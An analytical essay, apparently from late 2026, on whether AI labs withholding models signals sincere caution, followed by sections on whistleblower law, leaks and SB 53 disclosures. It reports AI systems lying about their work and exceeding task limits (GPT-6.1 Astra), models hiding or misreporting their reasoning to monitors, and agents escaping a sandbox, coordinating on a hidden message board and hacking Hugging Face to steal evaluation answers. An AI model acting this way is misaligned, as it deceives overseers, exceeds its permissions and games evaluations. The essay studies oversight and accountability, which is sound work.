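A competitor can collect large numbers of an expensive model's answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Thompson thinks distillation seriously threatens labs like Anthropic, because open models, mainly Chinese ones, can soon offer something similar for free. Keeping Mythos from the public would have made it harder to copy.

Anthropic was worried about copying by June, because Fable 5's safeguards cover attempts at distillation as well as hacking and biology. At launch, Anthropic also deliberately made Fable 5 less helpful to people building frontier models, without telling them when it did so. It expected the change to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later dropped the secrecy, and Fable 5 now openly hands such requests to Opus 4.8.

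Anthropic, quoted in Stratechery, said it imposed the hidden limits because it did not want to help other developers build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. That is a safety reason, but a company that cared only about keeping its lead would also want to avoid helping its rivals. Evidence that Anthropic tried to stop rivals from learning from its models therefore can't show whether it was motivated by safety or commercial interest.

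The choice of partners counts against the simplest version of the copying theory, because Google and Microsoft build their own models. But the lab could still be limiting access to prevent copying, since it can bind about 50 known organisations by contract and monitor how they use the model much more easily than it could with anonymous customers.

### Comparing the explanations

The table sets out what each explanation would lead an outsider to expect.

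| | Cyber risk | Too few chips | Fear of copying | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | General release once safeguards work | Release once chips arrive or the model is cheaper to run | Release once the lab can block copying | Release after nine weeks, with new safeguards and a month after the SpaceX deal |
| Price | No clear expectation | High, then lower | High enough to discourage copying in bulk | $25 and $125 per million tokens, then $10 and $50 |
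| Partners | Organisations that maintain important software | Few users, preferably paying | No rival model-builders | About 50 organisations, including Google, with free usage |
| Safeguards | Blocks on hacking | Limits on each customer's usage | Blocks on distillation and on building rival models | Blocks on hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, and limits on help with rival models |

The timing does little to show which explanation is right, since the safeguards and the chips arrived at about the same time. The fall in price favours the capacity explanation, though Anthropic might have charged less simply because it expected many more customers. The choice of partners favours the cyber-risk explanation. So does the $100 million of free usage, which at list price would cover 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. A company trying only to save chips would be unlikely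 to give away that much, though Anthropic did not have to deliver it all at once.

The best evidence of caution is a restriction that Anthropic kept after the wait for a public release ended. Since June it has sold Fable 5 to everyone while limiting Mythos 5 to approved users. The two run on the same underlying model and cost the same per token, so a shortage of chips cannot explain why only one is public. Mythos 5, which has fewer built-in restrictions, goes to people who defend computer systems, and in October Anthropic began letting qualified security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Cyber risk is the natural explanation for these limits.

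Cyber risk alone may not explain the April decision. The leaked draft suggests that Anthropic would have waited for a more efficient model even without the cyber risk, and the announcement suggests that it would have waited for safeguards even if efficiency had not been a concern. If both are true, either reason would have been enough by itself.

### When is holding back a costly signal?

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how actions can reveal information that words can't. In his model of the job market, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but able applicants find education easier. Suppose an able worker earns 2 and a less able one earns 1, and each unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able one 1. If employers accept 1.5 units of education as proof of ability, an able applicant will get that much, spending 0.75 to earn 1 more. A less able applicant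 won't, because the same gain would cost 1.5. Employers can then use education to tell the two apart, even if it taught the applicants nothing.

Expense alone would not separate the two kinds of applicant. If education cost both kinds 0.75, both would get the diploma and employers would learn nothing from it. So a lab's decision to hold back a model is evidence of caution only if holding back is harder for a company that cares only about profit than for one that cares about danger.

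Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the paper that preceded Altman's effort to remove Toner from OpenAI's board. They treated Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its first chatbot until after ChatGPT's release as a costly signal. They also distinguished four kinds of cost, each with some parallel in the Mythos case.

| Kind of cost | How it works | Nearest example in the Mythos case |
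|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | A public promise is embarrassing to break | Promising a public report on the project within 90 days |
| Sunk cost | The lab pays at the start and cannot recover the money | Donating $4 million to open-source security groups |
| Instalment cost | The lab keeps paying over time | Losing sales in each week without a general release |
| Reducible cost | The lab pays at the start but can earn it back | Developing safeguards that later make the model saleable |

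The $4 million donation was a real cost to Anthropic, but a tiny one. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the company's revenue was then running at over $30 billion a year, so it took in $4 million about every 70 minutes. The lost sales matter most. Amodei told Chang that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially, but he benefits if people believe this.

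How much revenue Anthropic lost by withholding the model depends on whether it had spare chips. A lab with 100 chips might earn $10 from each by running its old model and $12 from each by running a new one. If the old model already uses every chip, the lab earns $1,000 instead of $1,200 by withholding the new one, a loss of $200. If the old model uses only half the chips and the new one would use them all, the lab earns $500 instead of $1,200, a loss of $700. A chip shortage therefore gives the lab another reason to wait and lowers the cost of looking responsible.

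Suppose that labs sincere about safety hold back a dangerous model 50% of the time, and insincere labs do so 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 5, so a listener who thought a lab 50% likely to be sincere should raise that to 83% on seeing it hold back a model. If chips are scarce, insincere labs lose little by holding back, so suppose they do it 40% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.25, and the listener should go only to 56%. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, but Anthropic's decision in April 2026 is probably closer to the second case than the first.

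Amodei gave Chang another example of restraint. He said Anthropic had cut off access to its models in China, which cost it several hundred million dollars when that was a significant share of its revenue. This looks like a larger sacrifice for a company of that size, but it also hindered Chinese competitors who might have copied its models.

### Are the warnings advertising?

A lab could even recoup the money it loses by holding back a model, because calling a product too dangerous to sell also tells customers and investors that it is extraordinary. The writer and investor Malik (2026) complains that Anthropic named Mythos, controls who may use it and decides what story the public hears about it.

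This suspicion predates Anthropic. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive material. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Because OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, the delay cost it almost no revenue and was therefore only weak evidence of sincerity. Releasing the model in stages was still a sensible experiment, because nobody yet knew how people would use it.

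The case for caution was easier to check with Mythos than with GPT-2, because software maintainers could examine and repair the flaws Mythos found. But warning that a model is dangerous can also advertise it. If the warning brings in more business than the delay loses, a lab interested only in money would also hold the model back, so the delay would not be evidence that the lab is sincere.

Thompson asks why Anthropic released Fable 5 just two months after calling Mythos so dangerous. The two decisions are consistent if Fable 5's safeguards work, since the danger came from a model without them. People apparently found a way around the safeguards soon after the launch, which is some evidence that Anthropic released Fable 5 too early. But we can infer little from this about whether the company was honest in April.

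Thompson does not think Anthropic is lying, either. He thinks the company sincerely believes it must lead in AI because others take the dangers less seriously, and that this belief keeps leading it to do whatever is good for business. He points to Anthropic's decision to keep records of all Fable 5 use for 30 days, even for corporate customers whose records it had promised not to keep. The company said it needed the records to catch people trying to defeat the safeguards and would not train on them, but such data would be valuable for improving its models.

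If Thompson is right, proof that Anthropic's leaders are sincere would reassure outsiders less than they might expect, because people can honestly believe what suits them. Outsiders would learn more from what the company does when the cautious choice would clearly hurt its business, but so far they have seen few cases where they could be sure it would.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for telling users accurately what it had done. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t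 Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it went beyond its instructions without asking for further directions.

Anthropic had worried about what people would do with Mythos, while OpenAI worried about how its own model would behave. Safety and commercial motives are harder to separate in OpenAI's case. An assistant that exceeds its authority and misreports its work could be dangerous, but it is also a defective product, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might shelve it to avoid angering customers.

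The advertising theory fits this case badly. OpenAI announced the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. A company seeking publicity for its restraint would more likely have announced it first. The news also came shortly before OpenAI's developer conference, when the company would presumably have preferred to show off a new model. It is also unflattering to say that a product gives false accounts of its own work.

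However, the decision probably did not cost OpenAI much money. The company had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It therefore had new products to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI did give up an improvement for a month or two, because the cancelled model was meant to be better at working without human help.

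OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra late because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to a limited set of organisations before ordinary subscribers, The Next Web (2026) reported. In August the company had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, after an unreleased model reached outside computer systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause was potentially more expensive than the late release, because delaying training can set back every later model that depends on it, while delaying a launch postpones the income from one product.

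But outsiders cannot see a training run the way Spence's employers could see an applicant's diploma, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that it had paused and that it would otherwise have gone ahead. The kinds of restraint that require the most sacrifice may therefore be the hardest to use as signals. OpenAI also had another reason to pause after the model escaped, because it was already embarrassed and might be liable for the next accident.

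### Models that stay inside the company

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two labs no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen sources, who said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and hard, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some models appeared to hide their reasoning or to write misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

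OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. *OpenAI's Managing frontier AI risk*, published six days earlier, describes precautions for research and internal use as well as for public release. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It also said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

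The report is unlikely to be advertising, because its sources feared that their executives would put profit ahead of safety, and some wanted to stop the work on which the companies' value depends. A sceptic could again suspect a commercial motive, since Anthropic had sold its shares to the public only days before and a story about secret models of astonishing power might please investors. The report is better evidence that many employees are worried than that their leaders will act on those worries.

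Even if the labs do keep these models inside, they may not sacrifice much, because they can still use them to write code and design their successors. The more valuable a model is inside the company, the less the company gives up by not selling it, and the weaker the signal that it is acting out of caution.

Withholding a model from customers also does not remove the danger. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When a lab says it has held a model back for safety, outsiders should therefore ask whether its own staff still use it.

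### When the government makes the decision

In 2026 the US government also began to influence model releases, so a decision to hold back a model may reflect the government's motives as well as the lab's.

A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

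In a statement that Stratechery reproduces, Anthropic said that the government's letter did not explain its national security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It said a demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The warning apparently came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

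On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was holding back the wide release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Kahn (2026) reports in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic the same day it would relax the controls. He argues that Anthropic's troubles came largely from its refusal to court the Trump administration the way other technology companies do. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude.

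The government could therefore have acted against Anthropic out of concern about hacking, out of hostility to the company, or both. Its motives were just as mixed when it earlier refused to let 70 more companies use Mythos, since officials cited the model's danger and also wanted to protect their own access to it. The government can describe any of these motives as "national security", much as a lab can describe its own motives as "safety".

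OpenAI said it limited GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. That may well have been the real reason, but it doesn't explain why the government asked or whether OpenAI felt free to refuse. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued in October that the voluntary framework had become a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

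This secrecy makes it harder to judge the labs. In the earlier example, 50% of sincere labs and 10% of insincere ones hold back a model by choice. Suppose there are 100 labs of each kind, and the government secretly makes 30 in each group hold back. Of the remaining 70 in each group, 35 sincere labs and 7 insincere ones hold back by choice. In total, 65 sincere and 37 insincere labs hold back, and the public cannot tell which ones had no choice. A listener who thought a lab 50% likely to be sincere should then raise that estimate only to 64% on seeing it hold back, instead of 83%. If the government named the models it had delayed, even without giving its reasons, listeners could set those cases aside. Only the 35 sincere and 7 insincere labs that chose to hold back would remain, and the estimate would again be 83%.

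## How much can employees, leavers and leaks tell the public?

Employees often know more about a lab's decisions than the lab announces, but how much they can share depends first on the contracts they have signed.

### What OpenAI's leavers had to sign

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which they promised not to criticise the company. According to her summary of the terms, quoted in Willison (2024), the promise lasted for life, and a former employee could break it just by acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised OpenAI, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

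The agreement was especially misleading because it was secret. Outsiders can allow for a financial reason to keep quiet if they know about it. Before May 2024, they could see that few former employees criticised OpenAI, but they didn't know that those who did might lose money, so they could easily mistake silence for contentment.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, though a threat to do so can work even if the company never carries it out. In the same post, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely.

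On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees saying it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it was releasing "a majority" of them from the agreements. A commenter in *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that this might not cover everyone, and that anyone still bound would be unable to say so.

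Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says he put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down and he kept the money, but he could not have known that would happen when he refused, so his refusal was a costly signal that he cared about being free to speak.

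In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked the labs to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

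OpenAI has since stopped tying equity to silence, according to The Information. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that his company had never done this, but had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and was now removing them. Outsiders know less about the current terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain, and they stop a former employee from publishing the test results or messages behind her opinion of the lab. If she has no non-disparagement agreement, which would bar her from criticizing the lab, she can say that it is reckless but may not be able to show why. Outsiders would usually learn more from the evidence than from her opinion.

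### What the whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws override such contracts for certain reports to certain people. The table compares California's law, a bill in Congress and the European Union's rules.

| | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, with older state labour law | All employees for lawbreaking; safety staff also for catastrophic danger; not contractors | Violations of law, including SB 53; serious danger from a catastrophic risk | State or federal authorities, managers and colleagues able to investigate |
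| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, violations of federal law, and failures to deal with serious dangers | Federal authorities, Congress and people with authority inside the company |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | People with a work-related link to an AI provider, including contractors, shareholders and managers | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

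In California, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if her job involves "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could cover everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and that a court may have to decide which. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible.

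In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues warned that a lab could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, which would leave an employee who reported it unprotected. SB 53 closed this important gap by requiring the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, so any employee can now report a breach to the authorities. Insiders can check some promises that outsiders can't, such as one about how many employees will receive a risk report. But if a lab has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause, even an insider will struggle to show that it broke that promise.

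SB 53 also has a retaliation rule that resembles the test for an operative reason. An employee who sues must first show that her protected report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her for legitimate reasons anyway, according to the text published by FindLaw. The law puts this burden on the company because it knows far more than she does about what it would have done if she had not made the report.

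A disputed dismissal at OpenAI shows why it matters whether that rule applies. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Concerns about child safety might well fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only harm on a very large scale. If so, she would need some other law to make OpenAI justify the dismissal.

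The state's labour code lets regulators fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue for damages. LawAI thinks the fine is far too small to deter the largest developers.

The federal bill would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 in the U.S. Senate, which referred it to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand and pass such protections.

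The EU's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People can send it documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, as the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. At first the channel offered confidentiality, but the Commission warned users that the law did not yet protect them from retaliation for breaching a non-disclosure agreement, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Since 2 August 2026 the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models the same day, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes.

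European law also gives the most protection to people who go public. Article 15 of the Directive protects them if they have already reported a breach to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time. They don't have to report first if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting it to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. But many employees of American labs work in California, where European law may do little to protect them from their employer.

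### A lawful decision with a false reason

None of these laws is designed to protect employees who tell the public why a lab made a lawful decision. Suppose an engineer learns that her lab delayed a model because it was short of chips, although it told the public that the model was dangerous. The delay is legal and puts nobody at risk. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, so she could perhaps report the announcement to California's attorney general. But the lab may have said only that the model was dangerous, which was true, and let readers assume that was the reason for the delay.

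If her employer is publicly traded, as Anthropic now is, she could also tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that the announcement misled investors. The agency's whistleblower programme helped recover more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026). Either way, the official who received her report might do nothing with it or keep it confidential. If she instead posted the internal messages online, she would probably be breaking her confidentiality agreement without the protection of a whistleblower law.

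There is a reasonable case for protecting disclosures to officials but not to the public. Directors could hardly deliberate if any employee could lawfully publish their messages whenever she thought their explanation was incomplete, and an official can examine a trade secret without giving it to competitors. But the public then has to rely on people who are willing to publish without legal protection.

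### Do employees trust the internal channels?

Most whistleblowers report to their own company first. Three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had done so, according to a 2021 agency report cited in AIWI's *Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. SB 53 now requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel, to send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and to share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

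There is little data on whether employees know about or trust these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier labs and found that "a large share" did not know about or did not understand their company's system. It gave no percentages, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually distrustful. One insider found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected a report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations.

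Labs could answer some of these doubts by publishing how many reports they receive, how they resolve them and how many of the people who made them later leave. In 2025 AIWI found that none of the six labs it examined published such figures, though 54% of the roughly 70 Dutch firms in another study published statistics on their cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their whistleblowing policies, but not these figures. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) described OpenAI's January 2026 revision as the most comprehensive policy at any frontier lab at the time. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's channels ran through its own legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint.

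### Who speaks

The people who speak publicly about a lab are not a random sample of its staff, because unhappy employees are more likely to leave and leavers are freer to talk. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are seriously worried about how it makes safety decisions. In one year, 30 of the worried employees leave, and 15 of them say why in public. Another 90 people leave for ordinary reasons, and 3 of them publicly praise their old colleagues. The public hears from 18 leavers, of whom 15 (83%) are critics, although only 10% of the staff were worried.

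If the lab then gets 14 of the 15 critics to sign a non-disparagement agreement, the public hears one critic and three admirers, even though the lab's decisions haven't changed. Counting resignations is a poor way to measure how a lab behaves, so outsiders do better to examine what the leavers allege.

Current employees have reasons to hold back too. Many own equity that would lose value if the public became alarmed. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites evidence that groups become more dishonest when their members share a reward, and suggests that a rising company valuation could have this effect. Employees may also worry that an honest answer to an outside reviewer would breach their contract or be used in a later lawsuit as evidence that the company knew about a danger.

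*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* examined whistleblowers from a range of industries and found that speaking out had harmed the careers of roughly half of them (43–57%). Only 13% had reported anonymously. These cases all became known, however, so they reveal little about people who raised a concern, met resistance and gave up.

### Three insiders

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that the superalignment team had struggled to get computing power. The complaint was unusually specific, and he knew the facts at first hand. He joined Anthropic later that month, so he soon had an interest in making OpenAI look careless, but OpenAI could easily have exposed a false claim about computing power. His remark that safety had taken a back seat to products is weaker evidence because it was his interpretation of other people's motives, and he may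 not have known why the leadership refused his team more computing power.

Jacob Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he left in September 2026. In a post announcing his resignation, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months, and his equity would have vested after two more, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might gain from Anthropic's embarrassment, but he criticised OpenAI too, so that stake does little to explain his accusations.

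Coxon's sacrifice makes it likely that he meant what he wrote, but it does not make him well informed about Anthropic's decisions. He feared that pressure to race would make the company cut corners in future, but he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. That concession is the most useful thing he said for judging Anthropic's past decisions, because it weakened his own case. It still reflects only one researcher's experience over four months.

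Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with part of Coxon's post and kept his job. Newport quotes his reply in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

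The employee's admission that Anthropic lacked a plan for the central problem it was founded to solve deserves more weight than his claim that the company was trying its best. A loyal employee would probably make that claim whether or not it was true, but he had much less to gain from the admission, which he made weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He risked less than he might have elsewhere, since Anthropic evidently tolerates this kind of criticism, which is itself mildly reassuring about the company.

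Coxon and Hubinger also confirm each other better than two leavers would, because one had given up his stake in Anthropic and the other still worked there. Their agreement is good evidence that people at the lab sincerely think AI could kill everyone, and against the theory that such warnings are only advertising. A colleague, Samuel Marks, went further and wrote that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Here an insider admits mixed motives, though he was describing the industry and writing in a personal capacity.

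None of the three explained a particular board decision. Few employees could, because most were not present when the decisions were made. They can more often show that a factual claim behind a decision was false, such as a claim that a team received the computing power it had been promised. This can expose a pretext without revealing the real reason. Directors and senior executives know more about motives, but legal duties restrict what they may say more than what other employees may say. Murati's account of Altman was unusually valuable because she was a senior executive, described her own conversations under oath, and had wanted him to stay.

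### Anonymous sources and leaks

Anonymity lets people speak who would otherwise lose their jobs, but it hides most of what readers need to judge them. An unnamed person explained the OpenAI board's thinking to Axios in November 2023 and turned out to be largely right, but readers couldn't know that at the time. The reporter usually knows who a source is, so readers have to rely partly on the reporter's record.

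The number of sources matters less than their independence. More than two dozen people contributed to the November 2026 Axios report on unreleased models, so it is very unlikely that the account was made up. But if many of them worked on the same few teams and had discussed the same incidents with each other, their agreement would mainly show what those teams believed.

Leakers also choose what to leak, so an authentic document can still mislead. Someone who wants to show that money drove a decision can pass on the email about revenue and leave out the one about hacking. Anthropic's draft announcement describing its Mythos model as very expensive to run is better evidence in this respect, because the company leaked it by accident and nobody had picked it to make a point.

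The most useful thing about a leak is often the company's reply. When OpenAI confirmed a press report that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a named executive publicly gave a reason. Outsiders could compare that reason with the company's later conduct, which they could not have done with an anonymous tip alone. If a company's reply includes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, an employee who knows the truth can report it to the authorities.

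## What do current AI laws and company reports disclose, and what do they omit?

Since January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect, the largest AI labs have had to publish some information about catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The EU has its own requirements, and Anthropic must now report to its shareholders. Outsiders can learn a fair amount from these disclosures about labs' rules and tests, but very little about why a lab made a particular decision.

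### What California requires

SB 53 follows an approach that Bommasani and colleagues called "trust but verify". Labs choose their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and officials are supposed to check it.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its "internal governance practices". If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no particular standard for these disclosures, and developers need only say whether and how they manage a risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

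A large developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers must send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Labs submit the summaries and incident reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the public cannot obtain them under California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated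 report on incidents each year.

Labs may redact the documents they publish only where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, so avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason. A lab must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

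Whether a lab must legally justify a policy change can depend on which document it treats as its framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later it removed the policy's promise to pause. The legal duty to publish a justification may therefore not have applied, although Anthropic gave its reasons anyway.

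### The missing reports on withheld models

A lab must publish the transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. A lab that shelves a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, does not have to publish one.

Outsiders need to compare released models with withheld ones to learn whether test results affect a lab's decisions. Suppose two labs each finish 20 models and release 12. Lab A withholds most of the models with worrying test results. Lab B withholds eight models because it runs short of chips, regardless of their test results.

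| | Worrying, released | Reassuring, released | Worrying, withheld | Reassuring, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 3 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Lab B | 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

Each lab publishes 12 reports, 3 of them worrying, so their public records are identical. Only the results for the withheld models would show that Lab A was screening for danger and Lab B was not.

### How California has enforced its law

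In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said that language in its own safety framework was ambiguous. That may be true, but SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so an ambiguous rule protects a lab better than a clear one. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

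A more serious test came in July, when some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to an evaluation. OpenAI was using the evaluation to measure how well the agents could hack, and had turned off safeguards that normally block hacking.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met all these conditions. A state official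 testified at an August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

Even a mandatory report would have revealed little. It would have included the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. It would not have had to include who approved the test or whether anyone had objected to turning off the safeguards.

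OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and that 700 had joined the attack. But at OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. The public therefore learned far more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's managers did.

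California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The lawsuit may reveal more about OpenAI's decisions than any report the company files under SB 53, because courts can force companies to hand over internal documents.

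Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

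### New York and the European Union

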